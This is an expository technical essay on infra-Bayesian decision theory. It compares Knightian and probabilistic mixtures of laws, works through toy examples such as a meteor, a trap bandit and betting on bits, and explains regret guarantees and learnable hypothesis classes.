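A simplicity prior over complete descriptions of the environment gives a description that takes $n$ bits to write a weight of about $2^{-n}$. An agent can't use this prior directly, because many of the descriptions would take far too long to compute. We can instead replace each description with a law that it satisfies and that the agent can compute with. The law gets the description's weight, or the sum of the weights if several descriptions lead to the same law. The result is a probability distribution over tractable laws. If one of the original descriptions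 is exactly true, its law is also true and has at least as much weight as the description had.

Choosing the laws is the difficult part. The empty law is a coarsening of every description and takes almost no computation, so a designer could follow the recipe exactly and still produce an agent with nothing to learn. A description also has many possible coarsenings. Someone with a detailed traffic model could merge its states by district or by time of day, and neither resulting law need contain the other. The recipe has no rule for choosing between them. Nobody can work through all the intractable descriptions, so a designer would probably start by writing useful laws and use the recipe to guide their weights.

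Kosoy also suggests that the weights can set priorities for learning, a justification that doesn't depend on the argument about descriptions. Complex laws are usually harder to learn, so it makes sense to tolerate more regret under them. If an agent's average regret, weighted by the prior, is at most 10, then its regret under a law with weight 0.01 is at most 1,000.

### Leaving irrelevant things open

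An agent needs tight constraints only where they support a good policy. The traffic law could leave the split open because one setting of the lights made the split irrelevant. A law can also place almost no constraints on the outcomes of actions that the agent doesn't need to take.

Appel and Kosoy use laws of this kind to prove a result about sequential problems in which the agent can see the state. For each state $s$ and each time step, the law has one recommended action, a function $f$ that gives each possible next state $s'$ a number, and a constant $c$. After the recommended action, the law requires

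$$\mathbb{E}[r + f(s')] \ge c.$$

After any other action, anything can happen. Appel and Kosoy show that every law in the richer class they study has such a surrogate. The surrogate is true whenever the original law is, and an agent with low regret under the surrogate also has low regret under the original.

Suppose the only reward in the tiger example is 1 if the tigers are alive after ten years. Preventing poaching every year is then the best policy under the original law, with a guaranteed value of about 0.54. The designer could drop the limits on what happens when the group does nothing, and keep only the requirement that the tigers survive each year of protection with probability at least 0.94. The worst case for ten years of doing nothing would then fall from 0.11 to 0, but the best policy's guaranteed value would stay at about 0.54.

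This works only for the reward the designer had in mind. If protection became so expensive that the group had to consider skipping it in some years, the law would contain no useful information about what happens without it. A law meant to serve several goals has to constrain more.

### Whether the open part can respond to the agent

The designer also has to decide what Murphy can react to. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and the law leaves its location open. If the location can depend on the door the agent actually opens, no policy guarantees more than 0. If it can depend only on the agent's probability of picking each door, choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected value of 1/2.

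Kosoy's framework can express this second law even though Murphy always sees the agent's action before he responds. The designer treats each way of randomizing as a separate action and describes the outcome as a sequence of events. The prize's location comes first, and the law leaves it open. The choice of door comes next, with the odds the agent selected, wherever the prize is. The location and the door then determine the reward. Murphy knows the odds but can't react to which door the agent draws. The law is true only if the agent has a source of randomness that its environment can't predict or influence.

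Fixing some steps of a sequence and leaving others open is also useful without an opponent. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor treats a patient with three symptoms. One of them, B, may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands well, so the law leaves it open. Studies show how likely symptom C is with and without B, up to some constants that differ between patients. If C has probability 0.5 with B and 0.1 without it under some treatment, Murphy can give C any overall probability from 0.1 to 0.5 by controlling B, but no higher.

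Sometimes the environment responds to the agent's policy before the agent acts. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a clear box holds \$1 and an opaque box holds \$10 only if a predictor expected the agent to take the opaque box alone. If the predictor has accuracy $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $10(1-\alpha)+1$. The agent knew $\alpha$ and took one box whenever it was above 0.55. A designer who knew only that $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.9 could write a hypothesis that allows any value in that range. Taking one box would then guarantee at least \$6 on average, and taking both would guarantee at least \$2. But if the hypothesis left out the predictor and allowed the opaque box to be either full or empty, taking one box would guarantee nothing and taking both would guarantee \$1, so the agent would take both.

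### How tight to make a constraint

A constraint that is too tight makes the law false. Suppose the conservation group has data only from years with fairly good connectivity, and its designer caps the yearly chance of extinction without protection at 0.1. The law then guarantees that the tigers survive ten years without protection with a probability of at least $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If connectivity is poor every year, the probability is actually 0.11. A group that accepts a 0.35 chance of survival to save the cost of protection would then be relying on a false lower bound.

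This follows from the definition of regret, which takes the maximum only over environments that obey the law. An agent can have zero regret under a false law and still do very badly. Adding a wider law with the limit at 0.2 gives the class a true hypothesis again, but the agent then has to learn not to rely on the narrower one.

Equations are especially easy to violate. In the traffic example, the expected number of leisure trips, given everything that has happened so far, has to be the same every day. If it is 600 on weekdays and 650 on Saturdays, no law in the class is true. The designer could treat a week as one round, so that only the expected weekly total has to stay constant, but the agent would then change its settings only once a week.

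Another option is to add a margin. Appel and Kosoy do this in a proof when they replace an infinite class of laws with a finite number of "fattened" ones, each of which allows every distribution within a small distance of the original credal set. As with the adjustable law, how much this lowers an action's worst-case value depends on how bad the worst outcome is. A margin that lets Murphy change the probability of any event by at most 0.01 lowers that value by at most 0.01 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it can lower it by about 10 if one possible outcome is a loss of 1,000.

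## Choosing which uncertainty to average and which to treat as worst case

Once a designer has written several laws, some tight and some loose, the agent needs a way to combine them. The designer can give each law a probability and have the agent average over them, or give no probabilities and let Murphy choose among the laws. The same laws can lead to opposite behavior depending on this decision.

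### Two mixtures of the same laws

Write $v_i(\pi)$ for the worst-case expected reward of policy $\pi$ under law $h_i$. A probabilistic mixture with weights $w_i$ and a Knightian mixture of the same laws value the policy at

$$V_{\text{prob}}(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{Knight}}(\pi) = \min_i v_i(\pi).$$

The same urn holds 100 balls. One law allows at most 25 red balls, and another requires at least 75. The agent can choose a ticket that pays 1 on black, a ticket that pays 1 on red, or a sure payment of 0.55. The probabilistic mixture gives the first law a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

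| Choice | Value if at most 25 red | Value if at least 75 red | Probabilistic mixture | Knightian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on black | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ticket on red | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Sure payment | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The averaging agent takes the ticket on black, and the other agent takes the sure payment. Picking a color by a fair coin toss would guarantee only 0.5. The averaging agent would also prefer the sure payment to the ticket on black if the weight on the first law fell below $0.55/0.75 \approx 0.73$. The Knightian mixture has no such threshold because it doesn't assign weights to the laws.

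A minimum is never higher than a weighted average of the same numbers, so a policy's value under a Knightian mixture is never higher than its value under a probabilistic mixture of the same hypotheses, whatever the weights.

### The meteor

A reader of the 2020 post described an agent playing a bandit game in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling at any time. The reader wanted the agent to ignore the meteor and think only about its winnings, partly so that it wouldn't have to evaluate every possibility.

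The reply was that a probabilistic mixture already does something like this. For example, an agent could assign 95% probability to a law under which the game behaves normally and 5% to a law under which anything may happen. Under the second law, the agent may die whatever it does, so every action gets the same worst-case score and that law doesn't affect its choice.

The reader objected that a meteor would not make all actions equal, because pleasure and tearful goodbyes would still be worth something. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would therefore spend a lot of time on goodbyes. The respondent conceded this for full Knightian uncertainty, but not for the 95% and 5% mixture, in which the small value of a goodbye under the meteor law counts for very little.

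Suppose the worst case under the meteor law is a strike this evening, which would destroy the value of the agent's winnings but not of its goodbyes.

| Plan for the day | Normal law | Meteor law | Weights 0.95 and 0.05 | Knightian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 10 | 0 | 9.50 | 0 |
| Say goodbye all day | 2 | 1 | 1.95 | 1 |
| Call parents, then play | 9.98 | 0.5 | 9.506 | 0.5 |

Under the Knightian mixture, the agent says goodbye all day. The averaging agent calls its parents and then plays, because it loses almost nothing by calling if the day is normal. The reply gave such a call as an example of a small precaution that a meteor law could still prompt. A full day of goodbyes would beat playing only if the weight on the meteor law exceeded 8/9.

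### When a law drops out

A law $h_k$ drops out of a probabilistic mixture exactly if it gives every policy the same value $c$. The mixture then values each policy at

$$w_k c + \sum_{i \ne k} w_i\, v_i(\pi),$$

and the first term cannot affect the ranking. It makes no difference whether $c$ is high or low. A law under which a "meteor of bliss" makes everything wonderful forever drops out just as a law of certain doom does.

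A law that is only nearly constant has a limited effect. Let $s_k$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that $h_k$ gives to any policy. Including the law can then make the agent's choice worse under the remaining laws, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1, by at most

$$\frac{w_k s_k}{1-w_k}.$$

For the meteor law this limit is $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.053. The call to the parents costs 0.02.

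In a Knightian mixture, by contrast, if one law gives every policy the same value, lower than any the other laws allow, all policies tie. If that law's values differ even slightly between policies, that difference alone determines the agent's choice. This is why the agent chooses the goodbyes in the table, although it gives up 8 on a normal day to gain 1 on a bad one.

An agent that averages over laws may still act on a frightening one. Another reader of the 2020 post worried that the agent would destroy resources so that Murphy couldn't use them, and under some laws it has a reason to. Suppose the agent considers an ordinary law and an energy law, under which the harm Murphy can do grows with the amount of available energy. Burning the energy is worth 0.3 under either law, while acting normally is worth 1 under the ordinary law and 0 under the energy law. The averaging agent acts normally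 only if the ordinary law has a weight above 0.3. An agent with a Knightian mixture of the two laws burns the energy. According to the reply to the reader, an agent with many steps ahead of it would probably act normally at first and burn energy only if things started to go badly.

The agent can also hold laws under which disaster follows unless it performs an exact sequence of actions. If every sequence has such a law with the same stakes, the agent follows the sequence whose law has the most weight, and equal weights cancel out. Larger stakes can make up for a smaller weight. For example, a law with a weight of 0.001 under which one action avoids a loss of 10,000 adds 10 to that action's value, as much as a day's winnings in the meteor example. The reader compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines the choice. A designer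 can limit the problem by bounding the reward. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, a law can change the difference in value between two policies by at most its weight.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues compared averaging with worst-case treatment in a bandit problem where the possible loss is too large to ignore. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of paying −1000. The agent can keep playing after such a loss, so the problem is milder than a trap that does irreversible harm.

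The infra-Bayesian agent started with even odds on which arm gives more reward, and had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents started with the same odds but also had a prior probability that the world was risky. Some were greedy and always picked the action with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Regret here is how far an agent's expected reward falls below that of a policy that knows the true world.

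| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
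| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

We can infer how the agents played from these figures. If a pull of the trapped arm brings the catastrophe with probability $p$, its average reward is $0.7 - 1000p$, against 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull adds $1000p - 0.4$ to regret. At $p = 0.01$ this is 9.6, the median regret of the infra-Bayesian agent. The maximum of 960 then corresponds to 100 pulls, apparently the length of a run. In its median run in mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulled the trapped arm once. In mostly safe worlds, where each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, it pulled that arm 99 times out of 100.

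The Knightian mixture explains both results. Once the agent knows which arm is better in a safe world, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 per pull if the world is safe and −9.3 if it is risky. The other arm's is 0.3 in both. The agent compares the worst cases, −9.3 and 0.3, and pulls the arm with 0.3. It could test whether the world is safe by pulling the first arm for a while, but that would lower its expected reward in a risky world, which is the value it maximizes. So it uses ordinary probabilities to learn which arm is better in a safe world, then avoids that arm.

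The greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 values the better arm at $0.7 - 10 \times 0.01 = 0.6$ and pulls it. Every harmless pull makes a risky world look less likely, so the agent keeps pulling it until the first catastrophe. In a risky world, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, close to the observed rate of 0.65.

How likely would a risky world have to be for averaging to avoid the trap as well? If the agent gives it probability $q$, the better arm is worth

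$$(1-q)(0.7) + q(-9.3) = 0.7 - 10q,$$

which is less than 0.3 when $q > 0.04$. This is the threshold for a greedy agent that knows which arm pays better. A Bayesian that planned for all 100 pulls would accept a slightly higher risk. In a safe world the better arm gains it 40 over the run. In a risky world it would make about 63 pulls on average before a catastrophe told it to stop or the run ended, at a total cost of about 609. The gain outweighs the risk as long as $q$ is below $40/(40+609)$, or about 0.06.

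The experiment's misspecified prior therefore fell below the threshold of about 4%. A prior of 10% would also have been badly wrong in worlds that were risky 99% of the time, but a greedy Bayesian that had identified the better-paying arm would still have avoided that arm. The experiment supports Knightian treatment when a designer might mistake a serious risk for one below the threshold, but it doesn't show that averaging needs an accurate prior.

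The medians for the mostly safe worlds also don't show the full regret from averaging over uncertainty, because they leave out the rare risky runs. One run in a hundred with a regret of about 609 brings the greedy Bayesian's average regret to roughly 7, which is still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's average of about 39. Aryal and colleagues accept this higher regret as a consequence of maintaining Knightian uncertainty in a relatively safe setting.

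### What belongs in the prior

A designer who knows that one machine in a hundred carries a trap has good reason to use that number, which a Knightian mixture would discard. Even without such data, rough weights may be enough, since a wide range of priors is adequate in the trap bandit.

Weights also let the agent try out an optimistic law while limiting its losses. In another exchange about the 2020 post, a reader imagined a sequence of bits in which another agent chooses the odd-numbered bits and seems to favor 1 slightly. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them. The reply suggested giving the agent two laws, one that leaves the odd-numbered bits open and a more informative one. The agent could then bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

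Suppose the informative law gives each odd bit at least a 0.6 chance of being 1, whatever came before, and the agent can stake 1 unit at even odds that an odd bit is 1. A single bet gains at least 0.2 on average under this law and loses 1 in the worst case under the open law, so the informative law needs a weight above 5/6 to justify the bet. Now suppose the agent can bet on up to 1,000 odd bits but stops for good once it is 20 behind. Under the informative law it gains almost 200 on average, since its chance of ever falling 20 behind is at most about 0.0003. Under the open law it loses at most 20, so a weight above about 1/11 is enough. With a Knightian mixture the agent would still refuse to bet, because it would judge the plan by its worst case, the loss of 20.

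Averaging works well across laws, but Kosoy objects to averaging inside them too. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) asked her what an agent would lose by averaging over its credal set. Her main objection was that any average turns the agent back into a Bayesian, with guarantees only for environments that match its prior. She also raised a technical problem, which is that it's unclear what averaging over a convex set would mean in an infinite-dimensional space.

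Kosoy added that a wrong assumption about the odd bits can stop a Bayesian from learning the even ones, even if one of its hypotheses about the even bits is correct. Here is a case in which that happens. An agent has two complete models, and under both all bits are independent:

| | Chance that an even bit is 1 | Chance that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
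| Truth | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Model A is right about the even bits, and neither model is right about the odd ones. The odd bits fit B so much better than A that they outweigh the evidence from the even bits. After 100 bits of each kind, the data typically favor B by more than a million to one, so the agent becomes nearly certain, wrongly, that even bits are fair coin flips. Two laws that constrained only the even bits would avoid this, since the odd bits would not favor either.

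The failure depends on each model linking its claims about the even bits to its claims about the odd bits. If A and B both treated the odd bits as independent fair coin flips, they would fit the odd bits equally well, and the agent would learn the even bits correctly. It would still misprice bets on the odd bits. Averaging is less risky when a designer can separate the parts of the world this cleanly, but a complete model of a complicated environment usually has to make many linked assumptions.

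In her earlier interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that an agent might leave some bits out of its prior because they might follow a process that no computer can reproduce, and an agent that tried to assign a prior to them would know that it might fail. This suggests putting weights on the laws, which the agent can state and compute with, and using credal sets for whatever is too complex to model. Credal sets also suit anything that can respond to the agent's choices, since an opponent who knows the agent's fixed prior can exploit it.

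By this standard, the safe and risky worlds of the trap bandit belong in the prior, because both are simple and the agent can compute with either. The argument for treating them as Knightian instead is that the designer may have no data to set the weight, and the agent can't collect any without pulling the dangerous arm.

### A credal set of priors

The designer doesn't have to choose between one exact prior and none. Kosoy has suggested that the agent could have an "infraprior" instead, which allows ambiguity about the laws themselves as well as about outcomes. In its simplest form this is a credal set $W$ of priors. The value of a policy is then

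$$V_W(\pi) = \min_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\pi).$$

If $W$ contains a single prior, the result is the probabilistic mixture. If $W$ contains every possible prior, Murphy can put all the weight on the worst law, so the result is the Knightian mixture.

In the urn example, a designer might set a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for the weight of "at most 25 red". The ticket on black is then worth $0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.525$, so the agent takes the sure payment of 0.55. Narrowing the range to between 0.75 and 0.85 raises the ticket's value to about 0.56, and the agent takes the ticket. Murphy chooses a different prior for each action, giving "at most 25 red" its lowest weight when the agent bets on black and its highest when the agent bets on red.

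In the trap bandit, only the upper end of the range of priors for a risky world matters. If a greedy agent knows which arm gives more reward and its priors range from 0.001 to 0.02, it values that arm at $0.7 - 10 \times 0.02 = 0.5$ and pulls it. If the range extends to 0.05, the value falls to 0.2 and the agent avoids the arm. The designer no longer needs an exact probability, but must still judge whether the risk could exceed 4%.

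Kosoy made her suggestion about regret rather than value, and this changes the result for hopeless laws. For a set of priors, the regret to minimize is

$$\max_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, h_i, T).$$

With a single prior, minimizing this is the same as maximizing the probabilistic mixture, because the guaranteed values of the laws do not depend on the policy. With every prior allowed, it becomes the worst regret under any law. Kosoy says her papers with Appel and others use this standard. A law of certain doom gives every policy zero regret, so it does not affect the choice of policy here, even without weights.

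In the meteor example, an agent that minimizes its maximum regret plays, even though it assigns no probability to the meteor. Playing has no regret under the normal law and a regret of 1 under the meteor law, while saying goodbye all day has a regret of 8 under the normal law and none under the meteor law. In the trap bandit, once the agent knows which arm pays better, pulling that arm has a regret of 9.6 in a risky world, while pulling the other has a regret of 0.4 in a safe one. So of the two, the agent still picks the worse-paying arm.

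## What a learnable class guarantees, and what pessimism remains

A designer who puts a wide law and a narrow law in the same class wants the agent to benefit from the narrow law if it is true and to stay safe if it is false. An agent with low regret under every law in the class does both, without having to work out which laws are true. But it may still get much less reward than it could have, and more experience doesn't always eliminate the shortfall.

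### The central guarantee

Suppose an agent's policy has regret of at most $R$ over $T$ rounds under every law in its class $H$. Let $\theta$ be the actual environment and $r_t$ the reward in round $t$. The guarantee that Appel and Kosoy describe is then

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \;\ge\; \max_{h \in H,\ \theta \models h} V_h \;-\; \frac{R}{T}.$$

This follows from the definition of regret. If the actual environment obeys a law $h$, the agent's expected total reward is at least $T\,V_h - R$, so its expected average reward is at least $V_h - R/T$. This holds for every true law, including the one with the highest guaranteed value. In a learnable class, the average regret under each law tends to zero, so over a long enough run the agent's expected average reward exceeds that value or comes as close to it as we like.

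The agent doesn't have to identify the true law to get this guarantee. In the linear problems of Kosoy and Pathak, Murphy may never use some of the freedom that the true law gives him. The data then can't distinguish the true law from a tighter one, but the agent doesn't need to learn about options Murphy never uses. Their simplest algorithm starts with a small set of average outcomes that it treats as possible. It chooses the action with the best worst case within that set, and enlarges the set only when it observes an average outside it. Because the set starts small, the agent is optimistic at first, even though it always assumes the worst case in the set, and it becomes more cautious as the set grows.

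### A proof for infra-bandits

For infra-bandits, whose credal sets depend only on the current action, an agent can achieve low regret with a very simple policy. It usually plays the action with the best past average and explores the others less and less often. The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves this. The argument below is in terms of rewards between 0 and 1, with some details filled in.

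An agent with $K$ actions explores in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, trying one action per round, in turn. In every other round it plays the action with the highest average reward so far. Over $T$ rounds it explores about $\sqrt{T}$ times. As $T$ grows, the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks to zero, but the agent still tries every action an unlimited number of times.

Suppose Murphy obeys law $h$, and let $x^*$ be the maximin action under $h$. The law limits Murphy in every round, so each time the agent plays $x^*$, its expected reward is at least $V_h$, whatever happened before. A version of the law of large numbers that lets the odds change between rounds then implies that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the average reward from $x^*$ will almost certainly stay above $V_h - \varepsilon$ from some round $t_0$ onward. From then on, the highest average among the actions is also at least $V_h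 - \varepsilon$.

Now take any action and look at the last time the agent chose it for its record. If this happened after round $t_0$, the action's rewards up to that point averaged at least $V_h - \varepsilon$. Only that one play and later exploratory ones can have brought the total down. Adding up all the actions gives a total reward of at least about

$$(V_h - \varepsilon)\left(T - t_0 - K - \sqrt{T}\right).$$

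Dividing by $T$ and letting $T$ grow leaves $V_h - \varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the average regret tends to zero.

This policy doesn't use the hypothesis class. It has low regret under every infra-bandit with these actions, so it benefits from the most informative one that is true. In the interval bandit of Aryal and colleagues, where their agent never left arm 2, this one would switch to arm 1 if that arm kept paying more. It would lose very little if an adversary then cut arm 1's payments, the risk they warned about. Suppose arm 2's average is 0.4, and Murphy lets arm 1 pay at a rate of 0.7 for 100 pulls before cutting the rate to 0.3. After about 300 more pulls, arm 1's average has fallen to 0.4 and the agent leaves, having earned as much per pull as arm 2 guaranteed.

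So an agent can respond to arm 1's good record and still have vanishing average regret under the interval law. Pulling arm 2 forever avoids losing reward to exploration, and that loss matters over a short run. Over a long run, the agent doesn't need to stick to arm 2 to get the guarantee.

An agent that maximizes a probabilistic mixture of laws also learns, with no separate instruction to explore. *Performance guarantees* gives the conditions: the class must be countable and learnable, and the prior must give every law a positive weight. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for weights $w_i$, and let $\pi$ be a policy from a family that learns the class. Regret is never negative, and $\pi^*$ has the lowest weighted regret of any policy, so for each law $h_k$

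$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi^*,h_k,T) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,h_i,T).$$

The sum, divided by $T$, tends to zero. Some finite set of laws has 99.9% of the weight. The average regret of each law in that set tends to zero, and the remaining laws can add at most 0.001 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The same argument works for any percentage below 100. Dividing by $w_k$ loosens the bound for a law with a small weight but doesn't change the limit. The prior therefore affects how soon the agent does well under a law, but the agent eventually does well under every law with positive weight. Finding the optimal policy usually takes too much computation. The theorem also doesn't cover classes with traps that make learning impossible.

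### Two parts of the shortfall

The guarantee compares the agent with the best true law in its class. A critic who calls the agent pessimistic has a different comparison in mind, with what the agent could have earned in the actual environment. Let $V_\theta$ be the best average reward that any policy can earn in environment $\theta$, let $V_H(\theta)$ be the highest guaranteed value among the true laws in $H$, and let $\bar r$ be the agent's expected average reward. Then

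$$V_\theta - \bar r \;=\; \big(V_\theta - V_H(\theta)\big) \;+\; \big(V_H(\theta) - \bar r\big).$$

The class gap is $V_\theta - V_H(\theta)$. It is never negative, because a policy that guarantees some reward under a true law earns at least that much in the actual environment. It depends on the environment and on which laws the designer wrote, and it doesn't shrink with experience. The remaining term is at most the agent's average regret, which learning reduces. This term can be negative if the environment gives more reward than the law guarantees. With the urn of 10 red balls, for example, always betting on black earned 0.9 against a guarantee of 0.75, and the extra 0.15 offset the whole class gap.

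In the trap bandit, a designer can change the class gap substantially without learning anything new about the world. The Knightian mixture that Aryal and colleagues used guarantees 0.3 a pull, while the better arm earns 0.7 in a safe world, so the class gap in that world is 0.4. If the designer instead makes "safe" and "risky" separate laws in a class, the safe law is true in a safe world and guarantees 0.7, so the gap disappears.

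The agent then has to learn which law it can rely on, which it can do by pulling the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe and avoiding that arm afterwards. In a risky world, where each pull has a 1% chance of catastrophe, this policy adds about 960 to regret on average. Over 100,000 rounds that is less than 0.01 a round, while in a safe world the same policy earns 40,000 more than always avoiding the arm. Over the experiment's 100 rounds, the policy was worth trying only if a risky world was unlikely. The long-run argument also holds only if the agent survives the catastrophe.

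Regret could instead be measured against the best possible reward, which would include the class gap. Kosoy acknowledges that the weaker benchmark is a drawback accepted in exchange for weaker assumptions about the environment. Appel and Kosoy explain why a stricter benchmark can be impossible to meet. For some sequential problems with an adversary, regret against the best action in hindsight has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the horizon. No algorithm can avoid that regret, so the stricter benchmark would make learnable and unlearnable problems look equally bad.

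A designer can meet the weaker benchmark trivially. If the class contains only the empty law, every policy has zero regret, including the worst one available. Low regret is therefore evidence against pessimism only if the class gap is also small.

### Betting on the odd bits

The earlier example, in which an agent tries out an optimistic law by betting on the odd bits of a sequence, also illustrates both parts of the shortfall. Before each odd bit, the agent may stake 1 unit at even odds that the bit will be 1, or decline. Law $W$ places no constraint on the odd bits, and law $N$ requires each to be 1 with probability at least 0.6, whatever the earlier bits were. All the laws below require every even bit to be 1, so the agent can rely on that whatever the odd bits are.

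The guaranteed value per odd bit is 0 under $W$ and 0.2 under $N$. Suppose each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Both laws are then true, and an agent that knew the probability would always bet and gain 0.4 per odd bit. Now suppose an adversary sets each odd bit to 0 whenever the agent bets. Only $W$ is then true, and the best possible gain is 0.

The table compares three classes over 1,000 odd bits, with a suitable policy for each:

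| Class | Policy | Guarantee at probability 0.7 | Expected gain at probability 0.7 | Gain against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{W\}$ | Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{W,N\}$ | Bet, but stop for good once 20 behind | About 200 | About 400 | −20 |
| $\{N\}$ | Always bet | 200 | 400 | −1,000 |

If $W$ is the only hypothesis, the agent is as pessimistic as the critics fear. It would refuse to bet even after seeing a million odd bits, 70% of which were 1. Its regret is zero, and its entire shortfall of 0.4 per odd bit is class gap.

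Adding $N$ cuts the class gap to 0.2. Regret is also small under both laws. It is at most 20 under $W$ and less than 0.1 under $N$, where the agent is very unlikely to fall 20 behind. The stopping point has to rise for longer runs, but only slowly. With a million odd bits, stopping at 35 behind keeps regret below 0.2 under $N$ and at most 35 under $W$. Average regret therefore tends to zero under both laws, and the class is learnable.

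At a probability of 0.7, this agent earns about 0.4 per odd bit, twice what the class guarantees, because its policy keeps betting as long as it isn't losing. Another policy could have low regret under both laws and earn only half as much. Suppose the agent also stops betting once it is 200 ahead, because $N$ guarantees no more. Under $N$, this rule adds at most about 32 to its regret over 1,000 odd bits, and the addition grows only like the square root of the number of bits. But at a probability of 0.7, the agent usually reaches 200 about halfway through and gives up another 200. Low regret under $\{W,N\}$ therefore allows such a policy, and a designer who wants to rule it out needs a tighter law.

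When $N$ is true, the only advantage of the class $\{N\}$ over $\{W,N\}$ is a slightly smaller regret. When $N$ is false, $\{N\}$ guarantees nothing, and the agent can lose every bet. Keeping $W$ in the class protects against this and adds only a small, vanishing amount of regret. The wide law $W$ makes the agent excessively cautious only when the class contains no narrower law.

### A grid of tighter laws

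The designer can shrink the class gap further with a grid of laws. Let $N_q$ require each odd bit to be 1 with probability at least $q$, for $q = 0.51, 0.52$ and so on up to 1. $N_q$ guarantees a value of $2q - 1$ per odd bit. At a true probability of 0.7, all the laws up to $N_{0.70}$ are true, and the best of them guarantees the full 0.4. If the true probability were 0.704, the class gap would be 0.008. In general, a grid with steps of $\delta$ leaves a gap of less than $2\delta$ for any constant probability the grid covers.

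One policy can have low regret under all of these laws and $W$ together. It has to tolerate larger losses than before, because an agent with only a slight advantage can easily have a run of bad luck. At $q = 0.51$, the chance of eventually falling 20 behind could be as high as 0.45. Suppose the agent stops for good once it is $B$ units behind. Write $g = 2q-1$ for the average gain that $N_q$ guarantees per bet. The chance of stopping is at most $e^{-2gB}$, so the regret under $N_q$ over $T$ odd bits is at most

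$$g\,T\,e^{-2gB} \;\le\; \frac{T}{2eB}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

With $B$ close to $\sqrt{T}$, the regret is at most about $\sqrt{T}$ under $W$ and about $0.2\sqrt{T}$ under every $N_q$. For 1,000 odd bits and $B = 32$, the regret is at most 32 under $W$ and less than 6 under every $N_q$. At a true probability of 0.7, the agent is now guaranteed an average of about 0.39 per odd bit. It still uses the same maximin rule and assigns no probability to what Murphy will do within each law.

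### What "unknowable" means here

These results support much of Kosoy's reply that the agent is pessimistic only about the unknowable. The odd bits were only unknown, though they looked unknowable under $W$. With the grid in its class, the agent doesn't know the probability of a 1 beforehand, but over a long run it loses almost nothing by its ignorance.

But the grid itself leaves out some obvious patterns. Suppose the odd bits alternate strictly between 1 and 0. No $N_q$ in the grid is true, because half of the odd bits are certain to be 0, so the best guarantee is again 0. The betting agent roughly breaks even, while an agent that knew the pattern would bet on every second odd bit and gain an average of 0.5 per odd bit. The pattern takes only a few bits to spot, yet the betting agent may treat it exactly as it would treat an unpredictable opponent. A designer can close the gap between the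 two agents' gains by adding the law "every second odd bit is 1" in both possible alignments.

A law can also capture part of a pattern that the class can't express in full. *Performance guarantees* discusses a sequence that depends on whether each position is square-free, meaning that no square number above 1 divides it. Suppose the bit is 1 at square-free positions and 0 at the rest. A law with finitely many states can't describe the whole sequence, but it can require a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leave the other positions open. If the agent may bet 1 unit at even odds that a bit is 0, this law guarantees an average gain of 1/3 per position. An agent that knew the exact sequence would gain about 0.39, so these two simple constraints already secure most of the possible gain. Adding the multiples of 25 raises the guarantee to 0.36.

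However, the designer can't keep adding laws until the class contains every possible one. Suppose the class had a separate law for each possible sequence of odd bits, specifying that sequence exactly. If fair coin tosses determine the odd bits, every policy earns 0 on average. But the law that specifies the resulting sequence is true, and it guarantees about 0.5 per odd bit, since an agent that followed it would bet on the 1s and decline the rest. No policy can have low regret under all of these laws, so the class isn't learnable.

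A class restricted to sequences that some computer program can produce avoids this problem. The agent can handle any finite number of them by following one law until an observation refutes it and then moving to the next, with at most a small loss each time. *Performance guarantees* shows that a countable class is learnable if every finite part of it is. There are only countably many programs, so an agent could learn any computable pattern in the odd bits if it had enough computing power to run them all. An actual agent can learn much less, because it is limited to patterns it can express in a class that is learnable and that it has the computing power to use.

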